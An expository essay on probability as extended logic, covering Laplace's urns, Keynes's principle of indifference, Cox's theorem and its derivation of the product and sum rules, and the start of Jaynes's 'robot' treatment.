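# Probability as extended logic: Cox's theorem, symmetry and the objections

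## Deductive logic, plausibility and the counting of cases

Probability as extended logic is the view that probability theory generalises deductive logic to conclusions that a premise supports only to some degree. Deductive logic covers premises that prove or refute a proposition, but most premises do neither. A patient's symptoms, for example, usually leave a doctor with several possible illnesses. The question is whether logic still determines how strongly such a premise supports the proposition.

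The phrase "extended logic" comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for this kind of inference. Jaynes built on a theorem that another physicist, Richard Cox, published in 1946. The idea and some of the main objections to it were already in print by 1921, chiefly in the work of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the economist John Maynard Keynes.

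### Propositions and truth assignments

In propositional logic a proposition is a statement that must be either true or false. Symbols stand for the simplest propositions, and "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine them into longer formulas. An example from Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902) shows the machinery at work. There are three urns. Two contain only white balls and one contains only black balls, but nobody knows which is which. Let s₁ stand for "urn 1 is the black one", and s₂ and s₃ for the same statement about urns 2 and 3. The premise, X, is that exactly one of the three symbols is true. Written out, it is

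(s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ s₃) ∧ ¬(s₁ ∧ s₂) ∧ ¬(s₁ ∧ s₃) ∧ ¬(s₂ ∧ s₃).

A truth assignment is a choice of true or false for each symbol, and it describes one possible case. Three symbols have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 truth assignments. X is true in three of them, one for each urn that might be black, and false in the other five, where none, two or all three of the symbols are true.

A proposition A is a logical consequence of X, written X ⊨ A, when every truth assignment that makes X true also makes A true. The urn premise implies that at least one urn is black, and that urns 1 and 2 are not both black. Neither s₁ nor ¬s₁ follows, since s₁ is true in one of the three remaining cases and false in two. Two formulas are logically equivalent when they agree on every truth assignment, and equivalent given X when they agree on every assignment that makes X true. "Urn 1 is not black" and "urn 2 or urn 3 is black" are equivalent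 given X. They are not logically equivalent, because if all three symbols were true, the first statement would be false and the second true. A formula is satisfiable if at least one truth assignment makes it true, and a premise that is not satisfiable is a contradiction.

Van Horn (2017) points out in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* that logic, so defined, also ranks some of the propositions that are neither certain nor impossible. Given X, "urn 1 is black" (s₁) implies "urn 1 or urn 2 is black" (s₁ ∨ s₂), but the reverse implication fails. The weaker statement is true in every case where the stronger one is, and in one more, so it must be more plausible. This gives a chain, which Van Horn calls the implication ordering, from a contradiction up through s₁ and s₁ ∨ s₂ to s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ s₃, which is certain. New information can merge steps in the chain. For example, once someone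 finds that urn 2 is white, s₁ and s₁ ∨ s₂ are equivalent and so equally plausible.

But implication leaves many pairs of propositions unranked. For example, neither s₁ ("urn 1 is black") nor s₂ ∨ s₃ ("one of the other two is black") implies the other, although almost anyone would call the second more plausible. Justifying that judgement requires more than implication.

### Plausibility and the rules of probability

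We write A | X for the plausibility of A given X, meaning the degree to which X supports A. We call A the query and X the premise. The notation does not yet require plausibilities to be numbers.

Plausibility differs from degree of truth. "This room is warm" may be only partly true at 19 degrees, even for someone who has read the thermometer. "Urn 1 is the black one" is either true or false, and its plausibility measures how strongly a given premise supports it. Theories of partial truth commonly compute the truth of "A and B" from the truth of A and the truth of B alone, but the plausibility of "A and B" can't be computed from the plausibilities of A and B alone. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are mutually exclusive and equally plausible given X. Then "s₁ and s₂" is impossible, while "s₁ and s₁" is exactly as plausible as s₁, even though each joins two equally plausible propositions.

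Counting is the simplest way to attach numbers to plausibilities. Let P(A | X) be the share of the truth assignments making X true that also make A true. For the urns, P(s₁ | X) is 1/3 and P(s₂ ∨ s₃ | X) is 2/3, which fills the gap in the implication ordering. Numbers obtained in this way obey the standard rules of probability:

- Sum rule: P(A | X) + P(¬A | X) = 1. More generally, P(A ∨ B | X) = P(A | X) + P(B | X) − P(A ∧ B | X).
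- Product rule: P(A ∧ B | X) = P(B | X) × P(A | B ∧ X).
- Bayes' rule: P(A | B ∧ X) = P(A | X) × P(B | A ∧ X) / P(B | X), provided P(B | X) is not zero.

The simple sum rule holds because exactly one of A and ¬A is true in each case. The general sum rule adds the cases for A to the cases for B and subtracts the cases where both are true, which were counted twice. For the product rule, suppose X is true in n truth assignments, B is also true in p of these, and A is also true in m of those p. Then P(A ∧ B | X) = m/n = p/n × m/p, where p/n is P(B | X) and m/p is P(A | B ∧ X). Exchanging A and B gives a second expression for P(A ∧ B | X), and setting the two equal and dividing by P(B | X) gives Bayes' rule.

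Laplace used the urns to illustrate the product rule. The three possible cases are these:

| Case | Urn 3 is white | Urn 2 is white | Both are white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 is black | true | true | true |
| Urn 2 is black | true | false | false |
| Urn 3 is black | false | true | false |

The probability of drawing a white ball from urn 3 is 2/3. After that draw two cases remain, and urn 2 is white in one of them, so the probability of a white ball from urn 2 is now 1/2. The product of these probabilities is 1/3, which matches the last column. If the ball from urn 3 had been black, a white ball from urn 2 would have been certain. Bayes' rule also gives the probability that urn 1 is the black one after a white ball is drawn from urn 3. That probability was 1/3 before the draw, and a white ball from urn 3 is certain if urn 1 is black, so the new probability is (1/3 × 1) / (2/3) = 1/2. Counting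 the two remaining cases gives the same result.

When the premises are contradictory, there are no cases to count and the share would be 0/0. Van Horn then sets every probability equal to 1, consistent with the logical rule that everything follows from a contradiction. With this convention, the product rule holds without exception.

None of this shows that plausibility has to behave like a count. The statement that probability extends logic combines three claims: that numbers can measure plausibility, that those numbers obey the rules of probability, and that the premise determines which numbers they are. One can accept one of these claims and reject another. Suppose somebody gives the three urns the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 instead of equal thirds. The probability that urn 3 is white is then 3/4, and the probability that urn 2 is white given that urn 3 is white is 2/3. Their product is 1/2,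 the weight of the one case in which both are white, so the rules still hold even though the numbers have changed. Knowing only which propositions are more plausible than others does not determine the rules either. Squaring the probabilities based on equal thirds keeps every proposition in the same order, but "urn 1 is black" gets 1/9 and "urn 1 is white" gets 4/9, which no longer add up to 1. Since a rescaling like this changes only the labels, the most anyone can hope to prove is that plausibilities obey the rules after a suitable rescaling.

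### Laplace's definition and the charge of circularity

Laplace accepted all three claims, at least in effect, because for him a probability was a ratio of cases. His essay, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, opens with a deterministic picture of the universe. An intelligence that knew every force and every position at one instant could calculate the whole future and the whole past, and nothing would be uncertain to it. Probability therefore depends on the reasoner's situation and is not a property of the events themselves. In Laplace's words, it is "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge". To find a probability, Laplace reduced the events in question to equally possible cases, meaning cases about which we are "equally undecided", and divided the number of favourable cases by the total number. This is the classical definition of probability.

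Laplace recognised that counting cases gives the right probability only if the cases are equally possible. If a coin is thrown twice, there are four cases (two heads, head then tail, tail then head, two tails). Three of them include at least one head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. His older contemporary d'Alembert counted only three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, tails twice), because a head on the first throw settles the question. Two of these are favourable, so he got 2/3. Laplace replied that d'Alembert's cases are not equally possible. The first has probability 1/2, because it combines two of the original four, and the others have probability 1/4 each. Adding the probabilities of the two favourable cases, 1/2 and 1/4, gives 3/4 again.

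The reply is surely right about coins, but it uses probabilities to decide which cases count as equal, when counting equal cases was supposed to define probability. The mathematician Henri Poincaré made this objection in *Science and Hypothesis*, using the probability that at least one of two dice shows a six. If we count ordered results, 11 of the 36 cases are favourable, which gives about 0.31. If we count combinations, so that "a three and a five" is one case whichever die shows which, 6 of the 21 cases are favourable, which gives about 0.29. Poincaré had no doubt that the first answer was correct, but defining probability as a ratio of cases gives no reason to prefer it. We have to add that the cases must be equally probable, and so, he concluded, we have "to define the probable by the probable". He also discussed Joseph Bertrand's geometrical puzzle about a random chord of a circle,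 in which two conflicting counts both seem to agree with common sense.

A natural defence is to define "equally possible" without referring to probability: cases are equally possible when the available information gives no reason to expect one rather than another. The principle of indifference assigns such cases equal probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) allows that this removes the circularity where there is no evidence at all, but such situations hardly ever arise. People know a great deal about coins, for example. Where there is evidence and it balances, one has to explain what "balances" means, and the obvious explanation is that each outcome has the same probability given the evidence, which makes the definition circular again.

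Van Horn avoids that account by defining the cases within the logic. A possible case is a truth assignment that makes the premise true, and he argues that the words "equally possible" can then be dropped. In Poincaré's dice example, six symbols for each die, with the premise that exactly one of each six is true, give 36 truth assignments. One symbol for each combination, with the premise that exactly one of those is true, gives 21. The second premise omits the information that a three and a five can come up in two ways, and adding that information brings the count back to 36. The count is no longer circular, but it is only as good as the premise. It also still needs an argument for giving truth assignments equal weight, because a definition cannot establish that.

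### Keynes's logical relation

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, kept the idea that the premise determines the plausibility but rejected the assumption that plausibility is always a number. He held that a logical relation between premises and a conclusion entitles someone who knows the premises to a certain degree of belief in the conclusion. C. D. Broad (1922), a philosopher who agreed with most of the book, summed up its thesis as the claim that probability is a relation between propositions comparable to implication.

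The relation is objective in Keynes's sense: "A proposition is not probable because we think it so." People have different premises, but what a given set of premises makes probable is not a matter of opinion. A proposition can be called probable only relative to some premise, just as a place can be called distant only from somewhere else. A theory that was probable on the early evidence is still probable relative to that evidence, even if it is improbable relative to all the evidence now available. If X implies A, then X together with anything else implies A, but if X only makes A probable, further information can lower that probability. The urn premise gives "urn 1 is white" a probability of 2/3, which drops to 1/2 when urn 2 turns out to be white and to zero when urn 3 does too.

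Keynes did not think the relation could be defined in simpler terms, and he thought people must sometimes recognise it directly, as they recognise that a conclusion follows. He said nobody had produced even an impracticable method for putting a number on the support that three varied experiments give to a generalisation. In some cases he denied even that one probability must be greater than, less than or equal to another. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and he thought it reasonable to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. He pictured probabilities as lying on several paths from impossibility to certainty, and thought only those on the same path could be compared. Ordering propositions by implication similarly leaves some pairs that cannot be compared.

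An obvious objection is that insurers quote figures for almost anything. Keynes answered with the rates at Lloyd's of London on 23 August 1912 for insurance against each candidate winning the American presidency: 60 per cent for Wilson, 30 for Taft and 20 for Roosevelt. These add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three was certain of a 10 per cent profit. The rates could protect the broker without anyone believing they were accurate estimates of the candidates' chances. This shows that quoted figures are poor evidence of measurable probabilities, but not that there is no right figure.

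Frank Ramsey, then a young mathematician at Cambridge, found Keynes's non-numerical probabilities absurd. In a 1922 review he compared Keynes to a surveyor who cannot see whether a mountain hidden in mist is taller than the others, and so assigns it a non-numerical height. The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because a mountain has the same height whether or not the mist lifts. If probability is relative to evidence, it can change when the mist lifts, and Keynes had already said that new evidence gives a new probability rather than better knowledge of the old one. Ramsey's deeper complaint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, was that he could not perceive these logical relations at all, and that the people who said they could did not agree about them. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he instead treated the rules of probability as constraints on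 a person's own degrees of belief, because someone who breaks them can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

### How the division of cases changes the answer

Keynes accepted that some probabilities have numerical values. He thought such values arise where there are several exclusive alternatives of equal probability, so he needed a rule for recognising when probabilities are equal. The existing rule was the one he named the principle of indifference, and he began by showing that its usual version fails badly.

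Suppose someone knows nothing about the colour of a certain book. "This book is red" is either true or false, and there is no reason to prefer one alternative to the other, so its probability is 1/2. By the same reasoning, "this book is black" and "this book is blue" each have probability 1/2. The three statements exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 3/2. The probability assigned to red depends on whether the possibilities are divided into red and not-red or into individual colours.

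Keynes found the same fault wherever one alternative can be split and the other left whole. If a man is equally likely to live in Great Britain, Ireland or France, then he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But someone who started with the British Isles and France as the alternatives would have called them equally likely.

His remedy had two parts. First, he admitted that the principle depends on judgements of relevance. When we draw from an urn of black and white balls, we treat colour as no reason to expect one ball rather than another. But colour would matter a great deal if we drew with a magnet and the black balls were iron and the white ones tin. Second, he restricted the principle to alternatives that we cannot, given what we know, split further into possible, mutually exclusive alternatives of the same form. "Not red" splits into black, blue and the rest,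 so the principle does not apply to red and not-red. It can apply to countries, provided that the definition of "country" does not let one country contain two others.

The restriction changes the answer to one of Laplace's own problems. An urn holds two balls, each of which may be white or black. Someone draws a ball, replaces it, draws again, and gets white both times. Laplace wanted the probability of white on a third draw. He compared two hypotheses, one white ball or two, and treated them as equally probable beforehand. The first gives the observed draws a probability of 1/4 and the second makes them certain, so by Bayes' rule the hypotheses now have probabilities 1/5 and 4/5, and the answer is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10. But "one white ball" covers two arrangements, since either ball may be the white one. Keynes argued that the individual arrangements should be treated as equally probable.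 One white ball is then twice as probable as two beforehand, the probabilities after the draws are 1/3 and 2/3, and the answer is 5/6.

The restriction works well where there is a natural bottom level, as with balls and dice, but it helps less with the book. "Red" divides into crimson, scarlet and so on, and if the splitting never ends, Keynes's rule yields no number. Counting truth assignments always yields a number, and the numbers never contradict each other, because each count belongs to a single premise. If "red" is a bare symbol and there is no other information, its probability is 1/2. If the premise is that the book has exactly one of the colours red, black and blue, the probability is 1/3. If the premise is only that it has at most one of them, there are four cases and the probability is 1/4. In Keynes's discussion, a defender of the principle similarly argues that the incompatibility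 of colours is itself evidence. Keynes objected that this is evidence about colours and not about the book. The defender seems to be right as a point of logic, since a premise may contain either sort of information. But the probability now depends on the list of colours. Without looking at the book, someone whose premise names three colours gets 1/3 and someone whose premise names thirty gets 1/30.

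## Cox's derivation of the rules of probability, 1946 to 1961

The disputes over urns and coloured books were about which probabilities a premise determines. Cox, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, largely set that question aside and asked which rules probabilities must obey, however they are assigned. He published his answer, now known as Cox's theorem, in an article, *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), and reworked it in a short book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961).

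### Probabilities without frequencies

If we define the probability of an event as its frequency, the share of a long series of trials in which it happens, the rules of probability follow almost immediately. The product rule becomes arithmetic about shares of trials, as it was about shares of cases for Laplace.

Cox accepted the arithmetic but objected that people also use the same rules where there is no series of cases in which to count frequencies. His examples fit the frequency view progressively less well. The number of heads in a run of coin tosses varies from run to run, so a frequency makes sense. The mechanical equivalent of heat (the work that produces one unit of heat) has a single value, but one can imagine a long series of measurements with varying errors. For the fine-structure constant of quantum physics, part of the evidence was a theoretical argument by the astronomer Arthur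 Eddington that the constant's inverse is exactly 137, and such an argument can't be treated as a sample from a series.

The last example, from pure mathematics, concerns the fewest cubes needed to write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of cubes. Cox took it as proved only that the answer lies between 4 and 8. In tables running up to a million, numbers needing eight cubes soon stop appearing, then those needing seven, while those needing six become rare. The mathematician G. H. Hardy concluded that the answer was almost certainly not 8 or 7 and probably not 6. This is a judgement of probability about a number that has no statistical scatter, because logic fixes its single value, though nobody has yet worked it out.

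A frequency theorist could reply that Hardy's judgement is not probability in the strict sense. Cox answered that people reason about such cases by the same rules. A hypothesis about the origin of life loses credit if it needs two unlikely events, and loses less if either one would be enough. If the rules hold there, a derivation from frequencies can't fully explain why they hold.

Cox was therefore close to Keynes, whose *Treatise* was almost the first thing he had read on probability. But he found Keynes's axioms too complicated and arbitrary to serve as starting points, as if Euclid had listed Pythagoras's theorem among the axioms of geometry. He wanted assumptions that people would find obvious without picturing dice or urns.

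### The two assumptions

Cox assumed that plausibilities are numbers and that equivalent propositions have equal plausibilities. To this he added two assumptions about how plausibilities depend on one another. One concerns "and". There is a function F, the conjunction function, such that

A ∧ B | X = F(B | X, A | B ∧ X).

Cox illustrated this with a runner. Let B be the proposition that he can run to a distant place, and A the proposition that he can run back without stopping. To judge whether he can manage the round trip, one needs the plausibility that he gets there and the plausibility that he gets back given that he has already run there, and one seems to need nothing else.

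The book gives a more elaborate example. The medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville reported that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. His report is credible only if he was writing from memory, not imagination. Given that, his memory must have been sound, and given both, he or his informants must really have seen the Ark. Cox argued that a long calculation and a long run of luck at cards have the same structure, since each can fail at any step.

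The other assumption concerns "not". There is a function S, the negation function, such that

¬A | X = S(A | X).

Cox's reason was that whatever makes a proposition more probable makes its contradictory less probable. The two assumptions leave the forms of F and S open. Critics have disputed both assumptions, as well as the use of single numbers to represent plausibility.

Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, considered whether F could have arguments other than these two. The plausibility of "A and B" might depend on any selection from four plausibilities: those of A and of B, and those of each given the other. There are fifteen selections, or nine if one ignores the difference between A and B, and Van Horn eliminated five. One of the five uses only A | X and B | X. If B is the same proposition as A, it requires F(x, x) = x, where x is A | X. If B is ¬A, it requires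 F(x, S(x)) to be the value for impossibility. When A is exactly as plausible as ¬A, x = S(x), so both would have to be impossible.

Cox's choice is the simplest of the four selections that remain. Van Horn conceded that no completely compelling argument singles it out, although it strikes many people as right and he knew of no controversy about it. Jaynes defended it by arguing that someone who considers B first needs to think about A only if B is true, so the two plausibilities in Cox's formula, that of B and that of A given B, are the ones needed.

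### From grouping to the product rule

The proof begins with a triviality of logic: "A and B and C" means the same however one groups it. Write

x = C | X, y = B | C ∧ X, z = A | B ∧ C ∧ X.

If B and C are grouped together, their joint plausibility is F(x, y), and bringing in A gives F(F(x, y), z). If A and B are grouped together, their joint plausibility given C is F(y, z), and combining that with C gives F(x, F(y, z)). Both expressions are the plausibility of the same proposition on the same premise, so

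F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is the associativity equation. Cox assumed it holds for all x, y and z, but that requires a condition on which plausibility values occur, and he did not state this condition in his proof.

The equation rules out many functions, including the average, F(x, y) = (x + y)/2. With x = 1 and y = z = 0, F(x, F(y, z)) is 1/2 but F(F(x, y), z) is 1/4. Multiplication satisfies the equation, and Cox showed that, if F is smooth enough to differentiate, every solution becomes multiplication after a suitable change of scale.

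Cox's 1961 proof takes about two pages. Let F₁ and F₂ be the partial derivatives of F, that is, its rates of change in its first and second arguments, and let G be the ratio F₂/F₁. Differentiate the associativity equation with respect to x, then separately with respect to y, and divide one result by the other. A common factor cancels, leaving

G(x, F(y, z)) × F₁(y, z) = G(x, y).

Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) turns F₁ into F₂ on the left:

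G(x, F(y, z)) × F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) × G(y, z).

Differentiating the upper equation with respect to z and the lower one with respect to y makes their left-hand sides identical. G(x, y) does not contain z, so both derivatives are zero. The product G(x, y) × G(y, z) therefore does not depend on y. That can happen only if G(u, v) has the form k × H(u)/H(v), where k is a constant and H is a function of one variable, so that H(y) cancels in the product.

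Substituting this form for G gives F₁(y, z) = H(F)/H(y) and F₂(y, z) = k × H(F)/H(z), where F is short for F(y, z). Put together, these say

dF/H(F) = dy/H(y) + k × dz/H(z).

Each term contains a single variable, so each can be integrated separately. If w is the function whose logarithm is the integral of 1/H, the result is

C × w(F(y, z)) = w(y) × w(z)ᵏ,

where C is a constant of integration. Finally, this has to satisfy the associativity equation. One grouping raises w(z) to the power k and the other to the power k², so k must be 1.

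Apart from the constant, then, F is multiplication once every plausibility u has been replaced by w(u). Nothing prevents the replacement, since the original scale was arbitrary, and Cox simply adopted the new values as his plausibilities. Setting A equal to B shows what C is. "B and B" is just B, so C × (B | X) = (B | X) × (B | B ∧ X), and C is the plausibility of B given B. Certainty thus has the same value for every proposition. Someone who says "three chances in ten" is using a scale on which that value is 10, and percentages put it at 100. With C = 1 the result is the product rule:

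A ∧ B | X = (B | X) × (A | B ∧ X).

Cox pointed out that he could have taken logarithms and used a scale on which plausibilities add instead of multiply. That scale would be related to the usual one as entropy is to probability in statistical mechanics.

Cox's theorem does not need F to be differentiable, a condition that is hard to justify by common sense. Jaynes (1994), in *The Quantitative Rules*, traced the associativity equation from Niels Henrik Abel, who studied a version of it in 1826, to János Aczél, whose 1966 book on functional equations solves it in eleven pages without differentiation. Aczél's solution explicitly requires F to be continuous and strictly increasing in both arguments. Van Horn defended continuity by arguing that a tiny increase in the plausibility of B should not make the plausibility of "A and B" jump. He also found that Cox's original proof had tacitly assumed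 F to be strictly increasing in both arguments or strictly decreasing in both.

### Bayes' rule from the order of "and"

"A and B" also means the same as "B and A", so the product rule can be written in either order. Setting the two results equal and dividing by B | X gives Bayes' rule, as it did for counted cases. Cox derived it before discussing negation. The rule also implies that relevance is mutual. If learning B leaves the plausibility of A unchanged, then learning A leaves the plausibility of B unchanged, provided neither is impossible.

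The 1946 article illustrates the rule with two perfectly symmetrical dice, one of which the maker has misnumbered so that two faces, rather than one, have four spots. A four has probability 1/6 with the correct die and 1/3 with the faulty one. Someone picks a die without looking and throws it. Before the throw each die has probability 1/2, so a four has probability 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/4. If a four comes up, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the faulty die to (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/4) = 2/3. The probability of another four with the same die is then 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 5/18, slightly more than the original 1/4.

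### Negation and the sum rule

The product rule alone does not fix the scale, because if numbers satisfy it, so do their squares, cubes and all other powers. The negation function removes this freedom.

Since "not not A" is A, applying S twice must lead back to the start:

S(S(x)) = x.

Many functions have this property, including 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x), which both fall from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1.

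Cox needed another equation, which he found by working through "A or B". A more direct derivation of the same equation uses two propositions, D and E, where E implies D. For a die, E could be "it shows a six" and D "it shows an even number". We want the plausibility of "D and ¬E", which for the die means a two or a four. Let x be the plausibility of D and y the plausibility of ¬E, so that ¬D has plausibility S(x) and E has plausibility S(y).

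Taking D first, the product rule gives x times the plausibility of ¬E given D. The plausibility of E given D is S(y)/x, because "D and E" is just E. The result is therefore x × S(S(y)/x). Taking ¬E first gives y times the plausibility of D given ¬E. Since ¬D implies ¬E, the plausibility of ¬D given ¬E is S(x)/y, and the result is y × S(S(x)/y). Both calculations concern the same proposition, so

x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y).

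With S(x) = 1 − x and the die's usual probabilities, x is 1/2 and y is 5/6. The left side is 1/2 × (1 − 1/3) and the right side is 5/6 × (1 − 3/5), so both equal 1/3. With S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), which passes the double-negation test, the same x and y give 9/26 on the left and 5/14 on the right, so one proposition has two plausibilities.

To solve the equation, Cox again assumed that he could differentiate, this time twice. Write u = S(y)/x and v = S(x)/y, so that the equation reads x × S(u) = y × S(v). Differentiating with respect to x, with respect to y, and with respect to both gives three more equations. Together the four allow one to eliminate x and y, and what remains has an expression in u on one side and the same expression in v on the other. Since u and v can vary independently, the expression must be a constant, c. That leaves an equation in one variable t, where S′ and S″ are the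 first and second derivatives of S:

S″/S′ = c × (S′/S − 1/t).

Integrating once gives S′ = a × (S/t)ᶜ, and integrating again gives S(t)ᵐ = a × tᵐ + b, where m stands for 1 − c and a and b are constants. Substituting this into the equation that Cox was solving requires b = a², and double negation requires a = −1. The solution is therefore

S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m),

or, put differently, the m-th power of a proposition's plausibility and the m-th power of its negation's add up to 1.

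The number m can be any positive number, but it makes no difference, since powers of plausibilities obey the product rule as well as the plausibilities themselves do. Cox therefore rescaled once more, replacing each plausibility by its m-th power, and obtained the simple sum rule:

P(A | X) + P(¬A | X) = 1.

The squared urn probabilities, 1/9 and 4/9, are an example. Their square roots add up to 1, so m is 1/2 and the last rescaling restores 1/3 and 2/3.

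"Or" needs no separate assumption, because "A or B" is the negation of "not A and not B". So P(A ∨ B | X) = 1 − P(¬A ∧ ¬B | X). The product rule and the negation rule give P(¬A ∧ ¬B | X) = P(¬A | X) − P(¬A ∧ B | X) and P(¬A ∧ B | X) = P(B | X) − P(A ∧ B | X). Substituting both gives the general sum rule, P(A ∨ B | X) = P(A | X) + P(B | X) − P(A ∧ B | X).

### The same rules in odds

Suppose somebody who has never heard of probability measures plausibility from zero upwards, without limit, and combines the values by these rules:

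F(a, b) = ab/(1 + a + b) and S(a) = 1/a.

They look nothing like multiplication and subtraction from 1. But F passes the associativity test, because either grouping of three values gives abc/(1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc). Cox's proof then provides a way to find the hidden scale. Differentiating F gives F₁ = b(1 + b)/(1 + a + b)² and F₂ = a(1 + a)/(1 + a + b)². The ratio F₂/F₁ is a(1 + a) divided by b(1 + b), so H(u) is u(1 + u). The integral of 1/H is the logarithm of u/(1 + u), and the rescaling is

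w(a) = a/(1 + a).

This converts odds into probability, so odds of 2 (2 to 1 in favour) become 2/3. On the new scale F is ordinary multiplication, since w(F(a, b)) = ab/((1 + a)(1 + b)) = w(a) × w(b). The values for a proposition and its negation, a/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + a), add up to 1, so w does not need to be raised to a power.

Laplace's three urns, one of them black, can serve as a check. The odds that urn 3 is white are 2, and given that it is, the odds that urn 2 is white are 1. The odds that both are white are therefore F(2, 1) = 2/4, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 1/3. The odds against both being white are S(1/2) = 2.

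Bayes' rule is convenient to apply to odds. One multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and divides by the probability of the evidence if it is false. With the two dice, a four doubles the odds on the faulty die, because that die is twice as likely to throw a four. Learning only that a throw was not a four multiplies the odds by 4/5. On a logarithmic scale, each such report adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the odds "plausibility" in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He wrote the first draft in 1946, the year of Cox's article, and in his preface he names Ramsey, Keynes and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys among his main influences.

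### What "isomorphic to probability" means

Writers usually state Cox's theorem as the claim that any system of plausible reasoning that meets the assumptions is isomorphic to probability theory. In Van Horn's version, this means that a continuous, strictly increasing function p converts plausibilities into numbers from 0 to 1 that obey the product and sum rules. Because p is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the plausibilities and can be reversed. The system in odds is isomorphic to probability in this sense, so someone who uses it will agree with someone who uses probabilities about which of two propositions is more plausible.

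The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer probabilities to odds or percentages. It excludes any system that cannot be rescaled into probability. An example is the rule F(x, y) = min(x, y), which gives "A and B" the smaller of the two input plausibilities. This rule is associative, but no rescaling turns it into multiplication, because min(x, x) = x for every x, while a number multiplied by itself stays the same only if it is 0 or 1. The rule violates the theorem's assumption that F is strictly increasing. When x is already larger than y, raising x further has no effect, and anyone who wants to use the rule has to defend that behaviour.

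In his 1954 work on plausible reasoning, the mathematician George Pólya collected the qualitative patterns that mathematicians follow when they judge a conjecture they cannot yet prove. In one pattern, a conjecture A becomes more credible when its consequence B turns out to be true. If A implies B, Bayes' rule reduces to P(A | B ∧ X) = P(A | X)/P(B | X). So confirming B raises the probability of A unless B was already certain, and the less probable B was, the greater the increase.

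Jaynes (1996) reports in *Probability Theory* that Pólya thought his patterns resembled Laplace's theory only qualitatively. Jaynes, who was lecturing on Pólya's work in 1956, combined the patterns with Cox's theorem and concluded that if real numbers represent plausibility, only one set of quantitative rules is acceptable. This conclusion is correct, up to rescaling, for anyone who grants F and S. Pólya's patterns alone would not have been enough, since they give the direction of a change in plausibility but not its size.

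### Where the starting values come from

The rules bring frequencies back as a consequence. Suppose the premise says that an event has probability p on every trial, whatever happens on the others. The product and sum rules then give the probability that it happens exactly n times in N trials:

N!/(n!(N − n)!) × pⁿ × (1 − p)^(N − n).

For a fair coin, the probability that between 40 and 60 per cent of the tosses are heads is about 0.66 for 10 tosses and 0.96 for 100. An observed frequency is therefore good evidence about p, the probability of heads, although p was never defined as a frequency.

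Cox was explicit that his rules relate probabilities to one another and do not by themselves assign a number to every proposition. They fix only the values for certainty and impossibility, and those partly by convention. The sum rule implies that if A and ¬A are equally plausible, each has probability 1/2, but it does not determine when they are equally plausible.

To assign numerical probabilities, Cox turned to the principle of indifference: if exactly one of n propositions must be true and the premise does not distinguish between them, each has probability 1/n. Cox thought the principle was legitimate but could seldom be used, because the premise has to contain some relevant information yet nothing that favours one alternative over another. Such situations are rare outside games of chance, and people usually have to create them on purpose, for example by shuffling cards.

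He rejected the idea that a proposition has probability 1/2 when nothing at all is known about it. Let T be a tautology, which provides no information. By the product rule in both orders,

(A | T) × (B | A) = (B | T) × (A | B).

If A and B both had probability 1/2 given only a tautology T, the product rule would always make B given A exactly as probable as A given B. Cox called this "a monstrous conclusion". When a die is rolled, for example, a six is certain to be even, but an even number may be a two or a four. Cox decided that, given only a tautology, a proposition has no defined probability unless it is itself a tautology or a contradiction.

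The argument refutes the claim that *every* proposition has probability 1/2 on a tautology. It does not refute the narrower claim that a bare symbol has probability 1/2, which follows from counting truth assignments. Under that approach, "a six is an even number" is information that must be included in the premise, which is then no longer a tautology. If a stands for "six", b for "even", and the premise is only that a implies b, three truth assignments remain. The probability of a is then 1/3 and that of b is 2/3, while b given a has probability 1 and a given b has probability 1/2, so both sides of the equation equal 1/3. Cox's rules therefore allow starting values to be assigned on very little information, but do not determine those values.

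Cox did not think that most probabilities have precise values. Estimating one, he wrote, is usually more like measuring a trail of smoke, which has no exact length, than counting the children in a playground. The rules are still useful in such cases. Suppose a political commentator says that at least three other candidates are likelier than a certain man to win the nomination, and that even if he wins it, his chance of election is no better than even. Only one person can be nominated, so the man's probability of nomination is below 1/4. By the product rule, his probability of being nominated and then elected is below 1/8, so the odds against him are more than 7 to 1, even though nobody has given an exact probability for either stage.

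## Jaynes and the use of symmetry to assign probabilities, 1957 to 2003

Cox's rules can be used to combine a man's chance of nomination with his chance of election if nominated, but they don't supply those starting probabilities. Jaynes thought the consistency requirement behind the rules could also determine the starting values. He worked on this from his 1957 papers on statistical mechanics until his death in 1998, and his unfinished book was published in 2003. He looked for symmetries, which are changes to a problem that leave the available information unchanged and so should leave the probabilities unchanged.

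### The robot and its requirements

Jaynes presented the theory as the design of an imaginary robot that reasons from whatever information people give it. The robot keeps psychology out of the discussion, since nobody has to explain how human brains work in order to decide how a machine ought to reason. Anyone who dislikes its reasoning is free to design a different one. Jaynes's robot has to meet these requirements:

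- It represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
- Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. For example, if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, "A and B" must not become less plausible.
- If it can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way leads to the same result.
- It takes account of all the relevant evidence it has.
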